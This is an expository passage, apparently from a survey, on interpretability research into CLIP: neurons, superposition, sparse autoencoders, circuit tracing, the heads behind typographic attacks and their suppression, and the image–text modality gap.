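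OpenAI also looked for a neuron that stood for San Francisco but couldn't find one, even though CLIP often recognises that a photograph shows the city, and sometimes even which neighbourhood. The concept didn't seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suggested that the model might store this information as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

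In RN50, a smaller ResNet CLIP, the weights show how some multimodal neurons form. Each unit in the last layer adds the output of a unit in the previous block to a newly computed value. One unit responds to hats and to certain written words, including "cap" and some swear words. The corresponding unit in the previous block responds to ordinary pictures of hats, while the newly computed part responds mostly to trucks and swear words. Such combinations seem to be the exception, since about 86% of the units got more than 90% of their input from the previous block. The 86% figure is a rough estimate based on one synthetic image per unit.

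### Superposition

The Spider-Man neuron responds to very different pictures that share a theme. Polysemantic neurons, by contrast, respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. One in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding negative values leaves only the first feature. If the first two are present together, each appears at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out. This scheme, called superposition, works well as long as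 few features occur at once. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since all three features affect the first neuron here.

### What a neuron does through later heads

Measuring the role of a single neuron in a vision transformer is difficult. Its direct contribution to the picture's vector hardly varies between pictures. Switching it off and running the rest of the model reveals little too, because other neurons carry the same concept and later layers can compensate. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured something in between: what the neuron contributes to the picture's vector through all the later attention heads. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, this second-order effect is

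$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h,\,i}\big(\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\,p_i^{l,n}(I)\big)\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

The sums run over the later layers $l'$, their heads $h$ and all the tokens $i$. Here $p_i^{l,n}$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$, and $w^{l,n}$ is the fixed direction that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The first bracket depends on the image and is large if the neuron is active on a token that the class token attends to. The second bracket depends only on the weights and gives the direction in which head $h$ of layer $l'$ passes on the neuron's output.

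In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, second-order effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10, just before or among the attention heads with the largest direct effects. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of every neuron in layer 9 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations and let later layers adjust, it fell only to 52.3%. This suggests that the model compensates a great deal, so a large second-order effect doesn't mean that the model would fail without the neuron.

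Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures. This effect lay mostly along one direction in the space shared with text, although a neuron could in principle write in a different direction through every later attention head. The researchers could therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of a few words or sentences. One neuron in layer 9 points towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its effect is largest on pictures of boats and cars.

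To test whether such overlaps matter, they generated misleading pictures from the words attached to the relevant neurons. When CLIP had to tell dogs from deer, 22.7% of these pictures fooled it, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. In four other tasks the rate was between 5% and 8%, still higher than for any alternative they tried. The neurons' unrelated meanings therefore affect the output, but usually not enough to change the answer.

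The formula treats the attention weights as given. A neuron can also change where later heads attend and whether later neurons become active, but Gandelsman and colleagues did not measure these effects.

### Pairs of neurons and heads

A neuron's effect still combines what many heads do with its output. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* separates them. In a ResNet CLIP, a nonlinear step follows every addition, so the picture's vector doesn't split into a sum over layers. But the network ends with a single attention layer, and its output does split:

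$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{n,\,h}r^{n,h}(I),\qquad r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_{i}a_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

Here $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is head $h$'s attention to that position, and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of the head's matrix that corresponds to neuron $n$.

In the model RN50x16, approximating the contribution of each neuron-head pair by a single direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. Using a single direction for each whole neuron lowered it to 66.9%. The first result follows from the formula, since the image affects only a number that multiplies a fixed vector. The second shows that different heads pass on the same neuron's output in different ways, and that these differences help classification.

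Keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs and replacing the rest with their averages reduced accuracy by only about 5 points. Some pairs also have a narrower meaning than their neuron. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothes with butterflies on them. The automatic text labels did not capture this distinction, which was clear only from the images. Many pairs remain polysemantic, and the method covers only the last layer.

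### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Another approach is to give up the model's own units and learn new ones. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector $x$ from inside the model as a combination of a few features from its dictionary. A transcoder has the same form, but it predicts the output of an MLP from the MLP's input. With $y$ for the target, both compute

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

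and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,R(z)$$

For a sparse autoencoder, $y=x$, and for a transcoder, $y=\mathrm{MLP}(x)$. The entries of $z$ are the features' activations. Each feature has a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the output. The penalty $R$, such as the sum of the activations' absolute values, pushes most activations to zero. Many recent versions have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

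A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder approximates the computation an MLP performs. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with a transcoder and trace how one feature affects the next. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this in VLMs, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* trains a version of the transcoder for single attention heads.

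The features can serve as steering vectors. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different layers of CLIP and measured how precisely each feature changes the output. Suppressing selected features improved results on Waterbirds, a task with photographs of celebrities, and pictures with misleading text. This worked best in the middle layers. The place heads that Gandelsman and colleagues removed for Waterbirds were all in the last few layers, so features may make it possible to separate a bird from its background earlier in the network than the heads' direct contributions suggest.

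*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method for steering the class token without labelled images. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, steering at the last layer raised accuracy on all three datasets tested. These gains show that the features are useful for control, but they are weaker evidence that a feature stands for one concept, since amplifying a mixture of useful concepts could also raise accuracy.

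A dictionary can replace the original computation better for some tokens than for others. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) reconstructed each MLP's output from features in the same layer and all earlier ones, with 128 features active per layer and token. In ViT-B/32, the reconstructions explained roughly 90% of the variance. The researchers then replaced the MLPs with these reconstructions and measured accuracy on a hundred ImageNet categories.

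| MLPs replaced in ViT-B/32 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| All layers, class token only | 80.9% |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 80.4% |
| All layers, all tokens | 68.9% |

The MLPs' direct contribution to the class token matters little on ImageNet, so the good result for that token is less informative than the fall to 68.9%. Small errors in the early processing of image patches accumulate, and the model presumably builds its concepts at this stage. Ordinary transcoders, which use only one layer at a time, had the same problem and scored 70.1%.

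### Circuits made of connections

A list of neurons or features doesn't show how information travels between them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for circuits made of connections in two Base-sized vision transformers, one trained to classify ImageNet images and the other an OpenCLIP model. Their graph's nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge from $u$ to $v$ represents the part of $v$'s input that $u$ contributes through the residual stream. All the heads in a layer share one input node to keep the number of edges manageable.

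The method, Vi-CD, starts with pairs of pictures. In one picture, $x$, the object is present. In the other, $\tilde x$, software has cut the object out and filled the gap with plausible background. If $r_u$ is the output of component $u$, then the input to $v$ is

$$\mathrm{in}_v=\sum_{u}\big[\,i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Vi-CD goes through the edges one at a time. It removes an edge if switching it to the picture without the object changes the score for the target category by less than a set threshold.

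Żukowska and colleagues tested faithfulness by measuring how often the model still chose the right category when only the circuit's edges carried information from the original picture. In the ImageNet classifier, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges reached nearly perfect accuracy. The best alternative method, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges.

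This test is less strict than it sounds because the edges outside the circuit still carry all the background information, so the circuit has to account only for the object. Each test also uses pictures from a single category, all of which the full model classifies correctly, so a circuit that pushed every picture towards "zebra" would pass the test for zebras. The researchers partly address this by merging the circuits for two categories and showing that the merged circuit can tell the categories apart.

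They also repeated the search for each category with different sets of 128 pictures. Two circuits for the same category typically shared 60 to 80% of their combined edges. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the model, which may have several overlapping routes to the same answer. In that case, no single circuit is the correct one.

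Circuits for related categories overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones. The circuits for two corgi breeds share many edges, as do those for revolvers and rifles. But when the researchers searched for circuits that distinguish two categories, most of the edges they found belonged to the circuits of both. A category's circuit is therefore mostly shared with other categories rather than being a module for that category alone.

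An experiment on weapons provides better evidence of separability. CLIP sometimes matches a harmless photograph to a caption with an inserted weapon word. Żukowska and colleagues used the circuits for three kinds of gun to suppress weapon-related directions in the image encoder. The rate of these mistakes fell from 11.7% to about 5%, while ordinary retrieval stayed the same or improved slightly. Doing the same along random edges lowered the rate only to about 9%.

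### From patches to a concept

The closest anyone has come to tracing a whole path is a study of icons. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, asked how CLIP recognises an idea such as "angry", which has no appearance of its own. They suspected that the model goes through concrete things that stand for the idea, such as fire or a frowning face. They trained a transcoder for every layer of an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 and computed how strongly each feature $s$ affects a later feature or output $t$:

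$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}$$

where $a$ is a feature's activation. Starting from the score for "angry", they followed the positive connections back to the first layer, dividing the credit at each step in proportion to these weights. They labelled the features by checking which things tended to be in the picture when a feature was active.

Features for colours and simple shapes received most of the credit in every layer, but the share of features for objects and abstract ideas grew with depth. Human judges examined 300 of the strongest links between a concrete feature and an idea. They found a specific relation in 75% of the cases on which a majority agreed, compared with 23% for mismatched pairs. The strength of a link was barely correlated (about 0.07) with how often the two words occur together in training captions.

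Ding and colleagues then added noise to the features on the strongest paths. A fairly high level of noise on features that held half of the credit cut the probability of the right answer about sevenfold, while noise on random features had almost no effect. In a separate test, the circuit needed another 3 to 4% of highly active features from outside it to nearly restore the original score, so the paths are only part of the mechanism.

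The labels are less certain than the causal results. A feature can receive a label only if a language model judged that the labeled concept was in the image. A feature for both red and circles is therefore labeled "red" whenever the image has no circle, which hides its polysemanticity. The dictionary is also not very sparse, because it allows 1,024 active features, more than the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

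Even for these simple icons, the path has gaps. Ding and colleagues averaged each feature over all the patches, so their circuits don't show where in the picture a feature was or which head moved it. Vi-CD's circuits include the heads but don't show what information passes along each connection. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave attention to future work. Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, had already asked how information in the patches reaches the class token, and whether anyone could describe the process as a circuit. Nobody has yet described such a circuit for an ordinary photograph from the pixels, through the choice of where each head attends, to the concept in the final vector.

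## The part of CLIP that reads words in pictures

If someone writes "Goose" on a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. Because the word and the animal correspond to different labels, this mistake provides an unusually clean test of whether CLIP processes written words separately from objects. If a few attention heads carry information about the word and little else, suppressing them should restore the label "cat" without making CLIP worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

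### A written word can override the picture

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read and then suggested attacking it with written words, according to the credits published with Goh and colleagues' paper. One of the model's multimodal neurons responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper. In another of its examples, a handwritten note saying "iPod" made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod.

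The weakness is widespread, but its size varies greatly. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested 99 CLIP-type models on 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them. The models had to choose between the object's name and the written word. The control was the same photographs with the writing painted over. Accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower on average when the word was visible. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, so it chose the word more often than the object. Training data also matters, since ViT-B/16 models trained on ten different datasets scored between 68% and 92% on the photographs with visible words.

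### Reading and seeing in the final vector

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suspected that CLIP confuses words with things because the two often appear together in its training pictures, for example on product labels and signs. Using only the image encoder, they first compared photographs with pictures of printed category names. For 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, the most similar printed name was the correct one, far above chance. The image encoder therefore links written words to what they mean.

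CLIP can also read made-up words. Given a picture of a made-up string of letters, it found the same string among 20,000 typed ones 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. Some of its reading must therefore work on letters or groups of letters, because a model that only recognised familiar words as whole shapes couldn't do this.

Materzyńska and colleagues then looked for the directions in the picture's final vector that encode written words. They trained a matrix $W$ to map the 512-dimensional vector to a smaller one, with a penalty $\lVert I-WW^{T}\rVert$ that keeps the new axes at right angles. One version, "learn to spell", brings pictures of words close to the matching typed words and pushes photographs away from their category names, while another, "forget to spell", does the reverse.

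| | Original vector | Learn to spell (64 dimensions) | Forget to spell (256 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ordinary photographs | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| Classifying photographs with an added word | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Matching pictures of real words to typed words | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |

This is close to a double dissociation, since each projection keeps one ability and nearly eliminates the other. The projection that suppresses spelling also raised accuracy on real attacks, from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, although $W$ was trained only on computer-generated text.

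Separating the two kinds of information lowers performance on ordinary photographs by six points. The result also applies only to the final vector. The same heads could compute both kinds of information and write them in different directions, so the result doesn't show whether CLIP has a separate mechanism for reading.

### Finding heads by where they attend

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for that mechanism inside the encoder. They added misleading words to ImageNet pictures and trained probes on the class token after every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model. The attention stages mostly added information about the word, while the MLPs tended to make it harder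 for the probes to find.

That pointed to attention heads. To rank them, Hufe and colleagues put text in a known place at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of a head's attention went there:

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{i\in M}a_i(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i(x)}$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the class token's attention to patch $i$ of picture $x$, and $M$ is the set of patches that contain text. In the Base model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy began to rise only after these heads.

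Dyslexify goes down the ranking and tries removing each head's contribution to the class token. It keeps the removal if accuracy on attacked pictures improves, and stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has dropped by a percentage point or when ten removals in a row have brought no improvement. The search selected 8 of the Base model's 144 heads and 24 to 29 heads in each of four larger models.

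Head 5 of layer 6, which had the highest score in the Base model, is an example. On most pictures without text, its class token attends mainly to itself, so the head moves little information from the patches. When text is present, attention shifts to the patches. Some ordinary ImageNet pictures also produced this shift, and many of them contained watermarks or copyright tags. Attacks became less effective when Hufe and colleagues forced the selected heads to attend more to the class token, and more effective when they forced the heads to attend more to the patches.

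Removing the selected heads raised accuracy on the attacked ImageNet pictures by 17 to 22 points and changed accuracy on the ordinary ones by less than one point. It also made the models worse at reading. When they had to identify words in cropped photographs from a short list, accuracy fell from about 56% to 25% for the Base model and from about 75% to 54% for the largest. This is good evidence of separability in one direction, since removing the heads impairs reading but largely spares object recognition. However, the largest model could still identify more than half of the words, so some reading must not depend on these heads.

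Dyslexify also worked on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one dataset, misleading text cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%. However, Hufe and colleagues found that detecting the text with ordinary software and blurring it gave better accuracy than Dyslexify on attacked ImageNet pictures in all five models, though it requires an extra step for every picture.

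### One dictionary for each head

A head can attend to a word without passing on anything about it. A team at the University of Virginia takes up this problem in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. The team first works out what each head sends to the class token, using a transcoder with a separate encoder for every head. If $x_h$ is the output of head $h$ before the layer combines its heads, the features' activations are

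$$z=\sigma\big([W_1x_1,\dots,W_Hx_H]+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The transcoder keeps only the 128 largest of these. Each feature draws on only one head, so it is clear which head it belongs to. A single decoder then combines the features to predict the attention stage's whole output, much as the layer combines its heads. The researchers trained these transcoders on ImageNet images for the last fifth of each model's layers.

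They use two scores to decide whether a head's features concern text. The first is the Clarity Score, the average similarity between the $n$ pictures that activate a feature most:

$$\mathrm{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\big(M_{\text{image}}(I_i),\,M_{\text{image}}(I_j)\big)$$

A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because the pictures it responds to look alike. A feature for printed letters may respond to a camera lens, a book cover and a watermarked landscape, which gives it a low score. The score requires no labels or added text. But a low score shows only that the pictures are varied, so a feature for a colour might also score low.

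The Text Attribution Score tests for text directly. The researchers shrink a picture along one side and print a word in the strip this leaves free. For a feature $c$ with encoder direction $w_c$, let $g_j=\langle v_j,w_c\rangle$ be what token $j$ offers to the feature, where $v_j$ is the vector that the head takes from that token. The feature's input is then the weighted average $b=\sum_j a_jg_j$. The attention weights $a_j$ come from raw scores $s_j$ through a softmax, which makes them add up to 1, so

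$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(g_j-b)$$

This is positive when token $j$ offers more than the average, in which case attending to it more would strengthen the feature. The Text Attribution Score averages the positive values over the patches with text, and the normalised version compares this with the other patches, $M'$:

$$\mathrm{TAS}(M)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\max\big(0,\,a_j(g_j-b)\big),\qquad \mathrm{nTAS}=\frac{\mathrm{TAS}(M)}{\mathrm{TAS}(M)+\mathrm{TAS}(M')}$$

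Suppose two heads attend to the same three patches in the same proportions, but one has a feature for letters and the other has a feature for cats.

| Patch | Attention | $g$ for letters | Attribution | $g$ for cats | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Cat | 0.3 | 0 | −0.36 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Background | 0.2 | 1 | −0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

Dyslexify's attention score is 0.5 for both heads. The normalised Text Attribution Score is 1 for the letter feature and 0 for the cat feature.

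A head's score is the average of its features' scores. Within each layer, the researchers select heads whose Clarity Score is more than one standard deviation below the layer's mean, or whose Text Attribution Score is far enough above the layer's mean. They call the selected heads "lexical" and heads with mostly object features "semantic". The cut-off for the Text Attribution Score requires tuning on a small set of attacked pictures, so only selection by Clarity Score needs no labels at all.

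### Suppressing the selected heads

To suppress a head, the Virginia team changes where the class token attends. With token 0 as the class token, the new attention weights are

$$a'_0=\beta,\qquad a'_i=a_i\,\frac{1-\beta}{\sum_{j\ge 1}a_j}\quad(i\ge 1)$$

At $\beta=1$, the setting they use, the class token attends only to itself, so it receives no information from the patches through this head. The head still updates the patch tokens as before.

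This happens on every picture, including those without text. A second version therefore suppresses a head only when it is unusually active. The researchers measure the length $\varphi_h(x)$ of the vector that head $h$ adds to the class token, and record its mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ on pictures without added text. They then suppress the head on a new picture only if

$$\frac{\varphi_h(x)-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}>\theta$$

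They choose the threshold $\theta$ separately for each model, using attacked pictures.

The table shows accuracy averaged over five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. Three of the four attack benchmarks (RTA-100, PAINT and the collection by Materzyńska and colleagues) mostly show everyday objects with misleading notes. The Virginia team made the fourth by having an image-editing model add neon signs, billboards, watermarks and other text to ImageNet pictures. Defense-Prefix, one of the baselines, puts a learned token before the category name in the caption.

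| | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
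| Clarity Score, only when active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text Attribution Score, only when active | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14 on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues. The average loss on ordinary pictures was a point or less, but ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points when heads were selected by Clarity Score. Suppressing the heads only when they were active reduced that loss to 0.4 points. Selection by Clarity Score didn't always give the best result. For ViT-L/14 on PAINT, it reached 67.3%, compared with 79.6% for Dyslexify, although PAINT has only 110 pictures.

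The researchers compared the heads chosen by Clarity Score with twenty random sets of late heads in each model, each set the same size as the chosen one. Suppressing the chosen heads raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 12.8 to 23.3 points, depending on the model. Suppressing random heads changed it by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 4 to 12 points. The chosen heads beat the best random set in every model, but by only 0.2 points in the largest one.

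### Is a dictionary for each head necessary?

The Virginia team argues that a dictionary shared by all the heads in a layer would mix reading with other functions. To test this, they trained shared dictionaries of the same total size. They suppressed each head alone, measured how much this helped on attacked pictures, and compared the results with each method's ranking of the heads. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

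| Ranking method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, one dictionary per head | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Clarity Score, shared dictionary | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Text Attribution Score, one dictionary per head | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Text Attribution Score, shared dictionary | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gradients alone, no dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Separate dictionaries clearly improve the Clarity Score but make no real difference to the Text Attribution Score. When the researchers suppressed the selected heads together, the heads chosen with the shared dictionary did slightly better. The shared dictionary also reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. The main benefit of separate dictionaries is that researchers can use them to find reading heads without adding text to any picture.

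The strong result for gradients alone is consistent with an earlier method from the same group. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) used random directions in each head's output instead of learned features, and looked for those whose attribution fell on text. A head's output has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so a random direction there is much more likely to align with something meaningful.

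The Clarity Score is also vulnerable to the failure it helps to repair, because it uses CLIP's own vectors to judge whether pictures are alike, and a shared written word can give unrelated pictures similar vectors. When the researchers added words from a set of five to the pictures used for scoring, the rank correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. Comparing the same pictures with DINOv2, which learned without captions, avoided the problem.

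### How separate is reading?

These experiments are evidence that some CLIP heads matter much more for reading than for recognising objects. Both scores vary continuously and the thresholds select only the extreme end, so the experiments don't divide CLIP into a reading part and a seeing part. Many heads in between remain unassigned, and some may carry both kinds of information. A full double dissociation at the level of heads would also require removing the "semantic" heads and showing that CLIP can still read. The Virginia team didn't measure how much its intervention impairs ordinary reading, so the best evidence on that comes from Dyslexify.

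The selected heads don't all pick out the same words. In ViT-B/16, one head in layer 10 picked out the word "cauliflower" on a picture of a boar but missed "pot" on a picture of a melon. A head in layer 11 picked out "pot" but only part of "cauliflower".

The Text Attribution Score may also measure something broader than reading. Replacing the printed words with scrambled letter shapes left the ranking of heads by this score almost unchanged in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). Heads with high scores therefore respond to script, whether or not it spells anything. Information about particular words must still pass through some of these heads, or suppressing them wouldn't weaken the attacks. In ViT-B/16, even replacing the text with a blank or solid border gave a ranking that predicted the heads' effects fairly well (about 0.55), so some of its "lexical" heads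 may only attend to the edges of pictures.

The separation is much weaker in the image encoders of VLMs. These encoders pass all their patch tokens to the language model, so keeping text out of a class token isn't enough. The Virginia team instead set the selected heads' whole output to zero. In Gemma 3 12B, this raised accuracy on the easiest set of attacked questions from 50.7% to 51.7%, while removing random heads raised it to 51.8%. Removing the selected heads worked better than removing random ones only on the hardest set. Qwen3-VL 8B gained about two points, and InternVL3.5 8B didn't improve. Heads that matter for reading in a VLM may also have other uses. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) describes heads in Qwen3-VL 2B that attend to a subtitle when the model is prompted for the text, but to a mouse when it is prompted about the animal.

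## How CLIP matches pictures with text, and why it loses relations and negation

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that CLIP's matching score uses only the class token's final state from the image encoder, so the last layer's patch-token outputs have no effect on it. Information about a relation such as "left of" could therefore be lost in the patch tokens, on the way from the patches to the picture's vector, in the text encoder, or in the comparison of the two vectors.

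### A caption selects a direction

Let $z$ be the picture's vector and $t$ the caption's vector, both scaled to length one. The score is their dot product, and the choice between two captions depends on the sign of

$$\langle z,t_1\rangle-\langle z,t_2\rangle=\langle z,\;t_1-t_2\rangle$$

A different prompt changes the direction $t_1-t_2$ along which CLIP reads the picture's vector, but it can't change the vector, because the image encoder never receives the prompt. (In a VLM, a prompt that comes before the picture can change the visual tokens.)

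Suppose the shared space has three dimensions. The first is positive for dogs and negative for cats, the second is positive for beaches and negative for snow, and the third is positive for photographs and negative for drawings. A photograph of a dog on a beach has the vector (0.60, 0.48, 0.64).

| Caption | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.86 |
| A photo of a cat | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −0.10 |
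| A drawing of a dog | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.10 |
| A drawing of a cat | (−0.8, 0, −0.6) | −0.86 |
| A photo of a beach | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.77 |
| A photo of snow | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 0.00 |

"Dog" scores 0.96 higher than "cat" with either template, because the template adds the same amount to both captions' scores. Comparing "beach" with "snow" measures a different property using the same three numbers. The real text encoder doesn't just add a template to a word, so the choice of template can change the direction between the two captions, and therefore the answer.

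Zhao and colleagues' Grad-ECLIP draws a different heatmap on the same picture for each caption, although the caption does not direct the encoder's attention. The maps differ because the method weights the image features by the gradient of the score, and this gradient depends on $t$.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, use this view of captions to separate the possible causes of a failure. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average vectors of two groups of pictures, such as those with a mug to the left of a table and those with it to the right. Let $\delta=t_1-t_2$ be the difference between the matching captions. How well the captions separate the two groups depends on

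$$\langle\Delta\mu,\delta\rangle=\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert\;\lVert\delta\rVert\;\cos\angle(\Delta\mu,\delta)$$

The product is near zero if the image encoder gives both groups similar vectors, if the text encoder gives both captions similar vectors, or if the difference between the image vectors is at right angles to the difference between the caption vectors. In the last case, both encoders represent the relation, but the score doesn't reflect it.

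### The gap between image vectors and caption vectors

CLIP places pictures and captions in separate regions of its shared space, and a linear classifier can tell their vectors apart perfectly. This separation is called the modality gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reviews several compatible explanations from earlier work. One is that the two encoders start with different random weights. An untrained network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone, and different weights produce different cones. Another is that the contrastive loss depends only on relative scores, so it does little to bring the cones together. A third, cited in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), is that a caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture,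 so the picture's vector contains a lot that the caption's vector can't match.

The gap is a natural suspect when CLIP matches badly, but a constant gap can't be the culprit. If every caption's vector had the same vector $g$ added to it, then

$$\langle z,t+g\rangle=\langle z,t\rangle+\langle z,g\rangle$$

and the last term would be the same for every caption. Leaving aside any rescaling to length one, the best caption for a picture would stay the best. The best picture for a caption could change, since $\langle z,g\rangle$ varies between pictures. Earlier attempts to close the gap by shifting the averages together, or by deleting the few coordinates that differ most, mostly made matching worse.

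Dhimoïla and colleagues tried to find out which concepts the two regions have in common. They trained sparse autoencoders on a million vectors from each of six dual encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. They assumed that a concept shared by pictures and text should have the same average squared activation in both. To encourage such features, they added a small term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\langle a_i^{\text{image}},a_i^{\text{text}}\rangle$$

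Here $a_i^{\text{image}}$ and $a_i^{\text{text}}$ are the feature activations for a picture and its caption, scaled to length one, and $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch. The weight $\beta$ is about 0.0001.

Most of the resulting features responded to both pictures and captions, including features for colours, objects and actions. A few very strong features responded to only one kind of input and were almost constant. Other one-sided features tracked things like bad cropping in pictures or patterns of names in text. Removing all the one-sided features nearly eliminated the gap. It changed retrieval recall by 0.125 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and by at most 0.021 for the other five models, so the shared features accounted for nearly all the matching in those five.

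The list of shared concepts depends partly on the dictionary. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard sparse autoencoders on CLIP tend to learn features for one modality only, while the extra term here favours shared ones. In tests on artificial data, the term didn't create shared features where none existed. But the dictionaries reproduced only 74 to 89% of the variance in the real vectors, and a weak signal for word order or position could easily be in the variance they missed.

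Closing the gap this way did not make CLIP better at matching, but it helped with vector arithmetic, such as adding "not red but blue" to a picture of a ruby to search for a sapphire. The resulting vectors looked more like those of real pictures, but accuracy on a fashion search benchmark stayed the same.

### What CLIP matches well and badly

The best-known test of spatial relations is What'sUp, which Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) introduced in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*. Its 820 photographs show pairs of household objects in sets of four, such as a mug on, under, left of and right of a table. For each photograph, the model chooses between four captions that differ only in the preposition. As a control, Kamath and colleagues edited 25 of the objects to be red, yellow, green or blue, and asked the models to choose the colour instead.

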